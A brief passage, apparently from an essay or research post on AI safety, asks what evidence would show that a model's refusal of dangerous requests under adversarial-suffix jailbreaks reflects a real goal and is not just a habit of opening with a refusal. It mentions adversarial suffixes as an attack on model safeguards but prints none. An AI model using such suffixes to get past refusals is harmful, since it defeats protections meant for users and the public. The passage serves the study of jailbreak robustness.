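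For adversarial suffixes, the most informative evidence would be a model that began to comply and then stopped because the request was dangerous, without a separate filter intervening. If it did this with suffixes unlike any in its training, and also declined related requests later in the conversation, we would have better reason to say that it had a goal and not just a habit of beginning its replies with a refusal.
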